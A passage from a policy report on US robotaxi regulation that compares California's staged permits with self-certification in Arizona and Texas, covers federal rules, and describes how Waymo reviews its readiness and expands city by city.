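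Waymo replied that neither body had found anything missing from its application or wrong with its safety plan. It also pointed out that the commission had rejected local vetoes in 2020 because they would create a patchwork of rules. Another 29 organisations and individuals wrote in support of the expansion, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving, the National Federation of the Blind of California, two bicycle coalitions and several chambers of commerce.

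Staff approved the letter on 14 August. They ruled the protests out of scope because their task was only to check Waymo's updated plan against the 2020 requirements. The effect on taxis and the question of local control were policy matters for the rulemaking, and safe driving on public roads was a matter for the DMV.

This was a reasonable reading of the rules, but it left nobody to consider the argument about trolley tracks before service began. The DMV had approved the larger area on 21 November 2025, the month before the power outage, so MTS could not have used the outage as evidence before the DMV decided. CPUC staff did not have the authority to reopen that decision. The DMV could still restrict Waymo's permit, but MTS could not trigger a restriction by protesting to the CPUC.

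Staff did look at part of the problem. On 1 May they asked Waymo for more information about how it protects riders during operational disruptions and how it keeps unaccompanied children from riding. The request covered the people in a stranded car, but not the effect on a trolley stuck behind it. Waymo described its incident response teams, the changes it makes to operations during a disruption and its messages to riders. Staff then allowed ten more days for protests and received none.

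Waymo began public rides in San Diego on 1 September (KGTV, *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday*, 2026). Two weeks later, the city council voted unanimously to urge the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). Local transport officials repeated the demand in November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, KPBS, 2026).

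### The case for and against local control

When a driverless car stops in the wrong place, the city's fire engines and buses get stuck. City staff often know which junctions or tracks are most likely to cause trouble. Cities also regulate taxis, so it seems odd that they have almost no say over robotaxis that pick up the same passengers on the same streets.

The main argument against a local veto is that trips cross city boundaries. A robotaxi from San Francisco to San José passes through many cities, and if one of them refused permission, the company would have to drive around it or give up the route. A veto could also protect local taxi businesses and leave passengers worse off. MTS's protest raised a safety concern and also defended an industry it regulates, and the two would be hard to separate if MTS could refuse permission. If a city did refuse, blind people and others who can't drive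 would lose a service that many of their organisations support.

These are good reasons not to give every city a veto, but they are weaker objections to narrower powers. Airports already have a veto over passenger service on their property, so Waymo needs permission from each one. This is manageable because there are few airports and a car can easily avoid them. Instead of a veto, a city could have the right to see incident data for its own streets, or to get a written answer to a safety concern before service starts.

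In 2024 California state senator Dave Cortese proposed letting cities and counties regulate driverless vehicles as they do taxis (Public News Service, 2024). The bill failed that year, according to Action Network's *Let the People Decide*, a campaign letter calling for counties to have the right to vote on driverless vehicles. A newer law, SB 1246, gives local governments a more limited role. From 2028 it will allow local penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

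SB 1246 lets a company enter a city without the city's permission but makes it pay for some of the trouble it causes there. This avoids most of the patchwork problem, but 30 minutes is a long time for a vehicle to block a fire engine, and even shorter delays can matter.

### The Track 1A proposal

The changes below were apparently still proposals at the end of October 2026. Commissioner Matthew Baker issued the proposed Track 1A decision in the new rulemaking on 4 September, and the commission could have voted on it from 8 October. On 30 October, KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles* still described the CPUC as in the process of adopting the rules. Ride-hail drivers and public employees had rallied outside the commission's meeting the day before to demand more local say.

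Existing CPUC rules require only companies in driverless deployment to make their ODDs public. Baker proposed extending this requirement to the driverless pilot and drivered deployment. Companies would publish a map and a list of the cities and counties where their vehicles may operate, along with the permitted hours, road types, weather and speeds. They would send the CPUC an update within one business day of the DMV approving a change.

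Tesla objected that an ODD can contain trade secrets, while Waymo and Zoox said the DMV's existing information was enough. Baker responded by making only these basic facts public, without the technical details behind them. Publishing these facts should help residents and local officials find out what a company is allowed to do. But San Francisco's county transportation authority had asked for notice before a change, and an update sent after the DMV's approval comes too late for a city to influence it.

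Waymo did not have to provide a new 30-day attestation when it added Los Angeles, and Baker proposed not to require one for future expansions either. He accepted Waymo's argument that the attestation is meant to ensure that a new fleet has some experience on California's roads, which an established company already has.

Los Angeles's transport department wanted a new attestation for some expansions, such as adding freeways. The November freeway ban gives its argument some support, since experience on city streets did not prevent trouble in freeway construction zones. But another 30-day attestation might not have helped much, because a company could truthfully attest to 30 days of driving even if its vehicles met no difficult lane closures or handled them badly. A useful requirement would have to cover the new conditions and how the vehicles performed in them.

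Baker proposed allowing airport trips in the driverless pilot. Before first serving an airport, a company in either driverless programme would need the airport's written permission, a DMV-approved ODD that includes the airport, and a safety plan that covers the risks to passengers there. For each further airport, it could either attest that its existing plan covers the risks or update the plan. The CPUC would publish the airports' permissions, as San Francisco's airport had asked.

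The company would have to wait for written approval from CPUC staff. In the pilot, however, staff would have to approve any complete submission, so this would mostly be a check on paperwork. Companies with safety drivers could start as soon as they submitted the airport's permission. Waymo and others that already serve airports without a driver would have 30 days to update their safety plans and could continue in the meantime.

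Los Angeles's transport department and two labour groups also wanted data on airport trips, including their effect on congestion. The companies said existing reports were enough, and Baker did not propose new ones.

A company would need CPUC approval before carrying passengers in a new type of vehicle. For driverless deployment, it would have to submit a Tier 2 letter with an updated safety plan and an explanation of how it will inform passengers about the vehicle and get their consent.

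At the same time, Baker would let staff grant some routine exemptions that now need a commission vote at the deployment stage, such as permission to use vehicles owned by a parent company. Nobody had contested requests for these exemptions, and staff had seen no safety problems from them. He would also stop requiring an exemption for vehicles that have no windscreen wipers or mirrors to inspect, if state and federal law don't require those parts.

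## Arizona, Texas and federal rules: permission on the company's own certification

To put driverless taxis on the road in Arizona or Texas, a company gives the state a plan for police and other emergency services and a signed statement that its vehicles meet the legal requirements. It does not have to drive a minimum number of test miles or describe a safety case, and no state official has to test the vehicles or review evidence of how they drive. This approach, called self-certification, leaves the judgement about readiness almost entirely to the company.

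### Arizona

Arizona's rules began as executive orders. Governor Doug Ducey signed the first, Executive Order 2015-09, to set out a process for developing and testing autonomous vehicles, according to the timeline in the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. In March 2018, the same month an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, he issued Executive Order 2018-04 to reflect advances in the technology. The Arizona Legislature put much of the second order into law with *House Bill 2813* (2021).

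The main provision is now the Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*. With a licensed driver on board who can take over, a company may run an autonomous vehicle on public roads without filing anything under this section. To remove the driver, it must submit two documents. One is a plan that tells police how to deal with the vehicle, based on a protocol that the state's Department of Public Safety issued in May 2018. The other is a written statement to the transportation department acknowledging that:

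- the vehicle complies with federal law and safety standards and carries the required labels, which must mention any federal exemption
- it will reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails
- it can obey the state's traffic laws, and whoever submits the statement may get the ticket if it doesn't
- it meets the state's title, registration, licensing and insurance requirements

The law has no approval step, so the company can start driving once it has submitted both documents. If either is missing, the transportation department can order the company to stop until it submits it. The section doesn't give the department power to stop a company for bad driving if both documents are complete. Police can still ticket the company, and other state laws still apply.

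Arizona has no stages like California's. The Arizona Department of Transportation (2025) describes separate processes for operating with and without a driver, but the statute doesn't require a company to complete the first before starting the second, and it doesn't distinguish testing from commercial service.

Companies that charge for rides face few additional requirements. State law defines an "on-demand autonomous vehicle network" as an app-based service that connects passengers to fully autonomous vehicles, explicitly including transport for hire. The transportation department's requirements for ride-hailing companies include registering the business with the Corporation Commission and identifying the vehicles, neither of which shows how well the vehicles drive.

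Justia's *28-9705. Commercial motor vehicles* (2021) allows driverless trucks to operate under the ordinary law for commercial vehicles, except for provisions that make sense only for a human driver. If someone is hurt or killed in a crash, a driverless vehicle must stop at the scene or as close to it as possible, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' summary of the 2021 bill.

### Texas before 2026

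Texas passed its first driverless law, Senate Bill 2205, in 2017. It set one standard for the whole state and overrode local authority over self-driving vehicles, as the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* explains.

The Texas law set few requirements. Its text appears in the deleted passages of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, which replaced much of it in 2025. A vehicle had to carry a recording device, comply with federal standards, be registered and insured, and be able to obey traffic law. Cities and state agencies could not add requirements of their own. An owner "may identify" a vehicle to the state as automated, but did not have to, so Texas had no reliable count of the driverless vehicles on its roads.

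### The Texas authorization

Under SB 2807, a company needs an authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (the Texas DMV) to carry goods or passengers commercially without a human driver. The law took effect on 1 September 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 28 May 2026, 90 days after the last of the new rules came into force. Operating without an authorization is now a misdemeanour, and each day is a separate offence. People who own an autonomous vehicle for personal use don't need an authorization.

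The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* describes the application for authorization. The company gives its contact details and acknowledges that each vehicle can obey traffic law, can reach a minimal risk condition, has a recording device, complies with federal law, and has the necessary registration and insurance. It also certifies that the Texas Department of Public Safety has the company's plan for emergency responders. The authorization is free and does not expire.

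The robotaxi firm in the earlier California example needed 100 days of driving and three DMV permits before it could serve its first city. In Texas it would fill in one form and list its ten cars by identification number, year, make and model. The Texas DMV would have to approve the application once it had verified that the application was complete. The firm would also need the ordinary state permit for ride-hailing companies. It could then serve Austin, Dallas or both, on whatever roads and in whatever weather it thought its cars could handle. If it bought 500 more cars, it would have 30 days to add them to its list.

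Several cities wanted the state to require more information from companies. *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025), from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles, summarises their comments on the draft rules. Dallas proposed that companies submit their crash history. Austin proposed that they disclose their SAE level and report major changes to their operational design domain (ODD), higher speeds and the removal of driver controls. The department replied that the legislature had not authorised it to require any of this. It accepted only Austin's request to clarify whether a company must report each vehicle it adds. Texas therefore has the identification number of every registered driverless car, but may not know where, how fast or in what weather the company has designed it to drive.

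Austin also asked about remotely operated vehicles. The department answered that a "human driver" is by definition someone inside the vehicle, so a remote operator doesn't count. It added that a vehicle qualifies as automated only if its system can operate at level 4 or 5 without human intervention. But companies don't have to describe in the application how often remote staff help the vehicles or what those staff do, which California now requires.

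### How Texas can withdraw an authorization

The Texas DMV can suspend an authorization immediately if a company fails to update its documents. It must lift the suspension promptly once the company sends them. If a vehicle is dangerous, the process takes longer:

1. The department notifies the company, summarises its evidence and gives the company a reasonable time to fix the problem.
2. The company fixes it and certifies that it has done so, with an explanation of how.
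3. If the company doesn't do this, the department decides to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict the authorization.
4. The company has 10 days to ask for a review, and the department has another 10 to complete it. The decision takes effect only when it becomes final.
5. If the company then asks for a hearing, it must get one within 60 days of the final decision. Otherwise it automatically gets its authorization back.

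A company can therefore keep a dangerous vehicle on the road during the time allowed for repairs and for up to 20 days afterward, but it may have to stop at once if a form is late. The department told Dallas that it can demand updated documents within five days when it suspects a safety problem. This gives the department some leverage, but a company that sends the documents on time can keep driving.

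A vehicle counts as a danger only if it is in unsafe condition and its operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. In a handout for police, the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles says that serious bodily injury includes a substantial risk of death, serious permanent disfigurement, and lasting loss of a bodily function. A stalled car that delays a bus for half an hour would usually not meet this standard, although California would record the stall as an immobilization.

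It is also unclear how the process would work for a software fault. The department reads the law as giving it power over individual vehicles, because the text refers to restrictions on "the vehicle". That works for a car with a broken sensor, but hundreds of cars may share the same faulty software. The department could presumably name them all in one notice, but it would still have to show that each was likely to cause serious injury.

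The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced a public complaint system and an online page where anyone can check whether a company is authorized. State and local police still enforce traffic laws. Under the 2017 law they treated the driving system's owner as the operator, but now the system itself is the operator and the authorized company gets the ticket.

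### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, when Texas did not yet require an authorization. The cars began with safety monitors, which Tesla removed in January 2026, according to *Waymo's Texas Robotaxi Fleet Vastly Outnumbers Tesla's, DMV Records Show* (2026), from the news aggregator Particle.news. But in August, Bonk could still say only that the fleet seemed to be operating fully autonomously (*Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, 2026). In California, the public can tell from the stage a company has reached whether its cars may operate without a safety driver. Texas has no equivalent, so outsiders had to watch the cars to work out whether they were driving unsupervised.

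The state's new list provided the first official count. The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026) reported that on 28 May 2026 Waymo had 577 registered vehicles, Tesla had 42, Zoox had 35 and Avride, a smaller robotaxi company, had 317. Quartz (2026) also reported 47 for Nuro, another autonomous vehicle company. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had predicted 500 robotaxis in Austin alone by the end of 2025.

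By registering, Tesla also certified its vehicles as level 4, although it had previously classed them as level 2. The two classifications could both have been correct when made, because a company can improve its software until a person no longer has to supervise it. A regulator would want to see what had changed, but the Texas process has no step where officials ask for this.

Mishra reported that, at the same date, Tesla ran a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area but lacked the approvals to offer autonomous rides there. Tesla could therefore carry passengers without a driver in Austin but not in San Francisco. It had not completed California's review, so this difference doesn't show that its cars would have failed.

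The difference grew with the Cybercab, a Tesla robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla was testing it on Austin's streets by July 2026 and launched it commercially on 3 September. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that the Texas list included 1,107 Cybercabs by late November, 285 of which Tesla had added in a single day. Riders had spotted only 518 of them, so the list is a better guide to how many cars Tesla is allowed to use than to how many are in service.

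Tesla needed no further state approval for any of this growth. In California, a company that already had a deployment permit would have needed to amend it to add a new model like the Cybercab. SB 2807 also exempted automated vehicles from the rule that ride-hailing cars must have four doors, removing an obstacle for small robotaxis.

### Aurora's driverless trucks

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, announced on 1 May 2025 that it had begun driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston. SB 2807 had not yet passed, so the company needed no special permission from the state. Aurora had voluntarily prepared a safety case, which it said it had completed before launch. Later that month, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer. Aurora said its system did not need the observer.

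A company can therefore produce much of the evidence California requires without a regulator asking for it. But Aurora chose the standard for its safety case and decided when it had met that standard. PACCAR had enough influence over Aurora to get a person back into the cab, but a city or another road user with the same concern would not have.

Since May 2026, Aurora and its competitors have needed the Texas authorization to carry freight without a driver. They can get it by filing paperwork alone, while California requires a million test miles before driverless trucks can be deployed. Mogg (2026) reported in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* that by October 2026 autonomous trucks, some with no backup driver, were sharing Texas roads with other drivers.

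### Federal standards and the Cybercab

Arizona and Texas both require companies to acknowledge that their vehicles comply with federal standards. Manufacturers certify that compliance themselves, and NHTSA can investigate only afterwards. The standards mostly cover the vehicle's equipment and crash protection, and they don't include a test of how well an automated system drives.

Many federal safety standards were written for vehicles with a human driver. A manufacturer that wants to leave out the brake pedal or mirrors can ask NHTSA for an exemption. Zoox asked for one and received approval in July 2026 for limited commercial use of its robotaxi, according to *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026). Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab met every applicable standard.

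NHTSA opened an investigation on the day of the Austin launch. The agency is examining the process and data behind Tesla's certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The investigation covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles.

Tesla's argument is plausible, since a brake pedal is useless in a car that nobody drives. NHTSA itself has proposed dropping the pedal requirement for vehicles that only drive themselves. But the proposal suggests that the requirement still applies, since otherwise NHTSA would not need to remove it. The agency has begun work on eight sets of rule changes and says that the existing standards remain in force until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026).

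Federal law generally limits an exemption of this kind to 2,500 vehicles a year, and Tesla registered more than 1,000 Cybercabs in Texas in under three months. If NHTSA finds that the Cybercab doesn't comply, one of Tesla's statements to Texas will also prove wrong. SB 2807 doesn't list an incorrect statement as a separate ground for suspension, so the Texas DMV would probably have to ask Tesla for a new statement and suspend the authorization if Tesla didn't provide one.

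### Crash reports and recalls

NHTSA also collects crash reports under an order it first issued in 2021. A company must report a crash if its automated system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, and the most serious crashes have the shortest deadlines. The order applies in every state, including Arizona and Texas, whose driverless laws don't require regular safety data. But it doesn't require companies to report how many miles they drive, so no one can calculate crash rates from the reports alone.

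NHTSA can also require a manufacturer to recall vehicles with a safety defect, and companies often start a recall themselves. In April 2026 a Waymo vehicle drove into floodwater in Texas, and the company recalled about 3,500 vehicles. The month before, another Waymo car had tried to go the wrong way in a Houston carpool lane, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Both incidents happened before Texas began to enforce its new law. A recall can correct a fault across a whole fleet, which may be hard to do through Texas's vehicle-by-vehicle process.

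### The SELF DRIVE Act

Congress is considering a bill that could change the states' role. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390) would require manufacturers to develop a safety case and would set up a national database of automated vehicle crashes. It would also let manufacturers build vehicles without manual controls.

A House subcommittee advanced the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February (The Lobby News, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill was still in committee in August. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, although its supporters could add its contents to a larger transport bill.

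The bill's final wording would determine whether it displaces state permits. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) described it as overriding state laws on autonomous vehicles. LegiPlex's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a summary from a bill-tracking service, mentions only state laws on manufacture and sale. Under the narrower version, California could argue that its permits regulate how companies operate vehicles, not how they build them. That argument would be hardest to make for the operational design domain (ODD), because California ties the permit to conditions that engineers design into the vehicle.

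Supporters want one national standard and say that automated vehicles could save lives by reducing human error. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Congress that an earlier draft of the bill would eliminate accountability to state and local governments (Brooks (2026)). A national safety case could be stronger than anything Arizona or Texas requires now. But if the bill also ended state permits, California could no longer require test miles or withdraw part of a permit.

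On 22 May a House committee voted 62 to 2 for a separate bill for trucks, the BUILD America 250 Act, which would require a safety case showing that an automated truck performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, explain that the bill would also turn NHTSA's crash-reporting order into a formal requirement. Despite their title, the full House had not yet voted. California's rules include no comparison with human drivers, so the federal test would be clearer on this point.

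### The case for each approach

Self-certification gives the decision to the people who know the system best. It gives up less outside scrutiny than it first appears to, since California's DMV also relies heavily on the company's own account. If driverless vehicles are safer than human drivers, every month of paperwork also leads to deaths they would have prevented. Companies will also take their business elsewhere. Cannon (2026) observed in *California sets rules for driverless trucking* that California lost considerable ground in trucking to Texas and Arizona.

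The company that decides when to launch also profits from launching early, while other people on the road share the risk. Tesla's shares rose more than 5% on the day it launched the Cybercab, according to the Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026). Lawsuits and damage to its reputation give a company good reasons to be careful, but both mostly come after someone has been hurt.

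Staged permits keep the number of people at risk small while evidence is limited. They also give the regulator a record of what it has allowed, which makes it easier to withdraw part of that permission. California could bar Waymo from freeways in November 2026 and leave its city service running because the permits distinguish between types of road. Texas can impose restrictions too, but its law doesn't require companies to report which roads they use.

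Nevada combines parts of both approaches. In August 2026 the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) approved paid driverless service by Tesla, Waymo and Aviari in the county that includes Las Vegas. Each approval depends on an ODD and limits the fleet for the first year, to 5,000 vehicles for Tesla and 1,000 for each of the others. Tesla's limit is high for a company that had 42 registered robotaxis in Texas three months earlier, but it gives the state a point at which to review the record.

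No available data show which approach produces safer driving, and differences in roads and weather complicate any comparison between the states. Waymo operates in all three, so its record reflects the company's own standards as well as each state's rules. Tesla has no driverless service in California to compare with the one in Austin. Another Particle.news summary counted 17 incidents involving Tesla's Austin fleet in federal records between July 2025 and April 2026, but did not give the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

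One state's decisions can also affect safety in another. After California's freeway ban, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*). Passengers in Texas and Arizona benefited from California's oversight without any action by their own states. A good safety record in Phoenix would show that a careful company can operate safely under self-certification, but not what would happen if every state relied on self-certification.

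| | California | Arizona | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before driverless robotaxi service | 100,000 test miles, half of them driverless; safety case description; collision and failure data; Passenger Safety Plan | Police interaction plan; signed statement | Emergency responder plan; signed statement; list of vehicles |
| Who checks it | DMV reviews driving safety; CPUC reviews passenger safety | No approval required | Texas DMV checks that the application is complete |
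| Stages | Drivered testing, driverless testing, deployment | None | None |
| New city or type of road | DMV must approve it | No new filing under the driverless law | No approval; update only if it affects the company's statements or emergency plan |
| Who can stop operation | DMV can suspend, revoke or restrict the permit | Transportation department, if the plan or statement is missing | Texas DMV, at once for missing updates, or after notice and time for repairs if a vehicle is dangerous |

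## How Waymo widens its service

Waymo follows much the same internal process in every city, whether the state requires a safety case or only a signed statement. This process is almost the only check before a launch in Arizona and Texas, while in California it runs alongside the state's approvals.

### From mapping to public rides

A typical launch has six steps:

1. People drive the cars by hand to map the streets.
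2. The cars drive themselves with a safety driver, whom Waymo calls an autonomous specialist.
3. Waymo removes the safety driver and carries only its own employees.
4. It invites some of the people who have signed up through its app.
5. It opens the service to anyone who downloads the app.
6. It adds territory and, in some cities, airports and freeways.

*Waymo's robotaxi expansion accelerates with 3 new cities*, a news report from November 2025, describes the early steps, when Waymo was sending cars to San Diego, Las Vegas and Detroit. The later steps in San Diego took under four months. Employees began riding without a safety driver in July 2026, and the first members of the public followed on 1 September. Waymo opened the service to everyone on 14 October and extended it north to La Jolla at the end of that month (Waymo, 2026).

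Waymo followed a similar schedule in Denver. It operated there with safety drivers for several months before employee rides began in July (The Colorado Sun, 2026). It took its first public riders there on the same day as in San Diego.

Starting with employees limits the risk to passengers, and employees are likely to report problems. It does less to protect people outside the car, because a cyclist faces the same driverless car whoever is riding in it. For them, the important step is removing the safety driver. After that, their risk depends mainly on how well the cars drive and how many there are.

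### Fifteen cities

Waymo served 15 US cities in November 2026, up from 11 in July. Quartz listed the 11 as Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston, Los Angeles, Miami, Nashville, Orlando, Phoenix, San Antonio and San Francisco. Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 on 1 September, by Waymo's own count (*Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, 2026). Las Vegas followed on 14 September, with rides around the Strip (Chen, *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*, 2026).

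On 17 November, the day Paoletto reported 15 cities, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gave 13 "operating areas". The lower figure may group some cities together or come from an older count. The total varies even within *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), which gives 13 metropolitan areas, lists 14 in a table, and reaches 15 by counting San José separately from San Francisco. Fifteen is the better figure because it matches the named launches.

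### Waymo's readiness review

California's DMV doesn't review most software updates. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company itself reviews its readiness before it releases safety-relevant software, enters a new area or introduces a new type of vehicle. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, sets out the 12 criteria for this review.

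| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users cause, compared with a reference driver |
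| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and strandings |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations with a high potential for injury, including the search for unknown ones |
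| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve known risks on time |
| Field safety | Whether staff watch the fleet for new dangers and act on them, if necessary by suspending service |

One reference driver Waymo uses for collision avoidance is a computer model of a person who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger. This is a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone.

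Three groups at Waymo take part in the decision. Each testing method has an owner, who proposes targets and writes a report on the new release. A steering committee of senior technical staff and managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board makes the final decision. It also approves the targets before the review begins, which makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result.

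The board can approve a release with limits. It decides which new conditions to include, such as denser fog, and how gradually to send the software to the fleet. It also sets the maximum mileage and divides it between cities. For example, it can allow fewer miles in a city where the cars have less experience of heavy rain. A California deployment permit sets no such mileage limit.

The internal review also covers the kind of problem that San Diego's transit agency raised in its protest to the CPUC. Under "impeded progress", Waymo compares stops and strandings, including the delays they cause to other vehicles, with target rates. But Favarò and colleagues do not publish those targets or any of the others, so outsiders cannot learn how often Waymo considers it acceptable for its cars to block a street.

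The board weighs all 12 criteria together and none automatically decides the outcome, so a good result on one could make up for a weak result on another. Favarò and colleagues defend this by arguing that no method can measure every kind of risk, and note that a single event has blocked a deployment in the past. This is a sensible way to treat imperfect measures, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of people whose employer wants to expand. A separate team writes the safety case and another reviewer checks it for bias, but they also work for Waymo.

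### Area and hours

Waymo began in the East Valley of Phoenix, where it took its first public riders in 2017 with a safety driver and opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020. Despite that experience, it went back to employee rides with a safety driver when it expanded to downtown Phoenix, a few miles away, in 2022 (Waymo, 2022).

Service area is now the limit that changes most often. On 27 October 2026, Waymo announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles within a week across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. New cities start small, such as Las Vegas, which had 24 square miles in October.

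Waymo now rarely extends its operating hours as a separate step. According to 9to5Google, California gave Waymo permission at the end of February 2022 to operate around the clock in San Francisco and charge fares. Those paid trips needed a safety driver because the CPUC did not authorise paid driverless rides until August 2023. By July 2026, Waymo was advertising 24-hour driverless service in all the cities it had fully opened.

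### Freeways and airports

The operational design domain (ODD) that the DMV approved in March 2025 already included freeways and all speed limits, but Waymo waited until November 2025 to offer freeway trips to the public. It started in the Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

*Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time* (James, 2025) reported that the company based this step on millions of freeway miles, including trips with employees and guests, along with other testing and operational preparation. Waymo's published crash comparison could add little to this evidence because it compared the cars with human drivers on surface streets, according to the company's January 2026 filing to the CPUC, *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). The mileage total also doesn't show how many temporary lane closures the cars met.

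Waymo later added freeway rides in Miami and Austin too. Dallas was next. Waymo planned to test there without a safety driver, which it called "the final step" before public freeway trips. In November 2026, it paused driverless freeway rides everywhere after California's ban.

At airports, another organisation can also refuse Waymo access. San José's airport opened to Waymo in November 2025, along with the freeways. San Antonio's airport followed on 14 October 2026, eight months after the first public rides in the city. Las Vegas's airport opened to Waymo on 21 October, five weeks after the service launched there. The cars use dedicated pick-up zones at two of the Las Vegas terminals, and Waymo gave access to its existing riders first.

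### Weather, vehicles and fleet size

Waymo's California ODD includes all rain and fog but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice on the road is widespread. The cars tend to slow down as fog or rain gets heavier. Waymo can also set tighter limits than the permit does and change them from hour to hour, for example by keeping cars off certain roads in bad weather.

Snow is the main condition Waymo could not prepare for in its earlier cities. Waymo chose Denver partly for its cold weather and designed its newer vehicle, the Ojai, for snowier conditions. But its public service there opened on 1 September, so by early December it had not yet operated through a full Denver winter.

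Waymo's driving system goes back to an earlier step when the vehicle changes, even if it has already driven millions of miles in another one. The Ojai, an electric van, carries the sixth generation of the system, while the older Jaguar I-PACE uses the fifth. The Ojai got DMV approval in November 2025 and CPUC approval on 14 August 2026. Five days later, Waymo opened it to all riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). The next model, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, still had a safety driver in July 2026.

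Waymo keeps exact fleet sizes to itself. The table shows the estimates for 1 September 2026 that Herger took from Bloomberg.

| Area | Vehicles | Square miles served |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | More than 1,200 | More than 330 |
| Los Angeles | More than 900 | More than 120 |
| Phoenix | More than 500 | 350 |
| Austin | More than 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | More than 200 | More than 100 |
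| Miami | More than 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | More than 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | More than 50 | 60 |
| Houston | More than 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio | Dozens | More than 60 |
| Denver | Dozens | 60 |
| San Diego | Dozens | 50 |
| Tampa | Dozens | 50 |

Waymo had at least seven vehicles per square mile in Los Angeles, compared with one or two in Phoenix. A fault that makes cars stop in the road would therefore cause more trouble in Los Angeles, even though Phoenix's service area was almost three times as large. A map of the service areas doesn't show this difference in density.

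### What carries over from one city to another

Waymo uses the same driving system in every city, so it doesn't start from nothing each time. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes its general approach to entering a new city. The company compares the system's performance there with a proven baseline, looks for local differences, adjusts the software where necessary and checks the result on the road and in simulation. Waymo says it finds fewer local differences in each new city than in the last.

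Waymo reuses test scenarios in the same way. Before starting driverless operation in a new ODD, it runs the software through a set of simulated conflicts. Its engineers then report how the new ODD differs from earlier ones and which scenarios they reused or created, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). A driver who suddenly cuts in front does much the same thing in Phoenix and Tampa, so that scenario is easy to reuse, but a junction layout found only in Tampa would need a new one.

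The readiness review also combines test data on the new release with driving data from older releases, if those data are still relevant to how the system behaves. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that different kinds of data justify different degrees of confidence. A driving record from Phoenix, for instance, is good evidence about ordinary traffic in Las Vegas but provides little evidence about ice in Denver.

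Some evidence has to be local. In each new area, Waymo has to make new maps, account for local traffic laws and contact the fire and police departments. It told the CPUC that its technology is "highly transferable" but that it still completes a thorough validation before driving without a safety driver in any new area. California counts only test miles driven in the state toward a robotaxi permit.

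Waymo relies heavily on its record in older cities when it expands to new ones. Its crash analysis up to June 2026 covers 270 million driverless miles, but only in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. When the company opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, it cited its overall safety record and months of local validation, but it published no separate results for that validation.

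This is hard to avoid, because a new city has no driverless record until driverless cars have driven there. The risk is that the company misjudges how similar the new city is to the ones it knows. In November 2025, Waymo (2025) described driving in Las Vegas as familiar and similar to driving in cities it already served. That may well be true of an average trip, but rare events vary more from place to place, and a company can easily miss a difference that it has never seen cause trouble.

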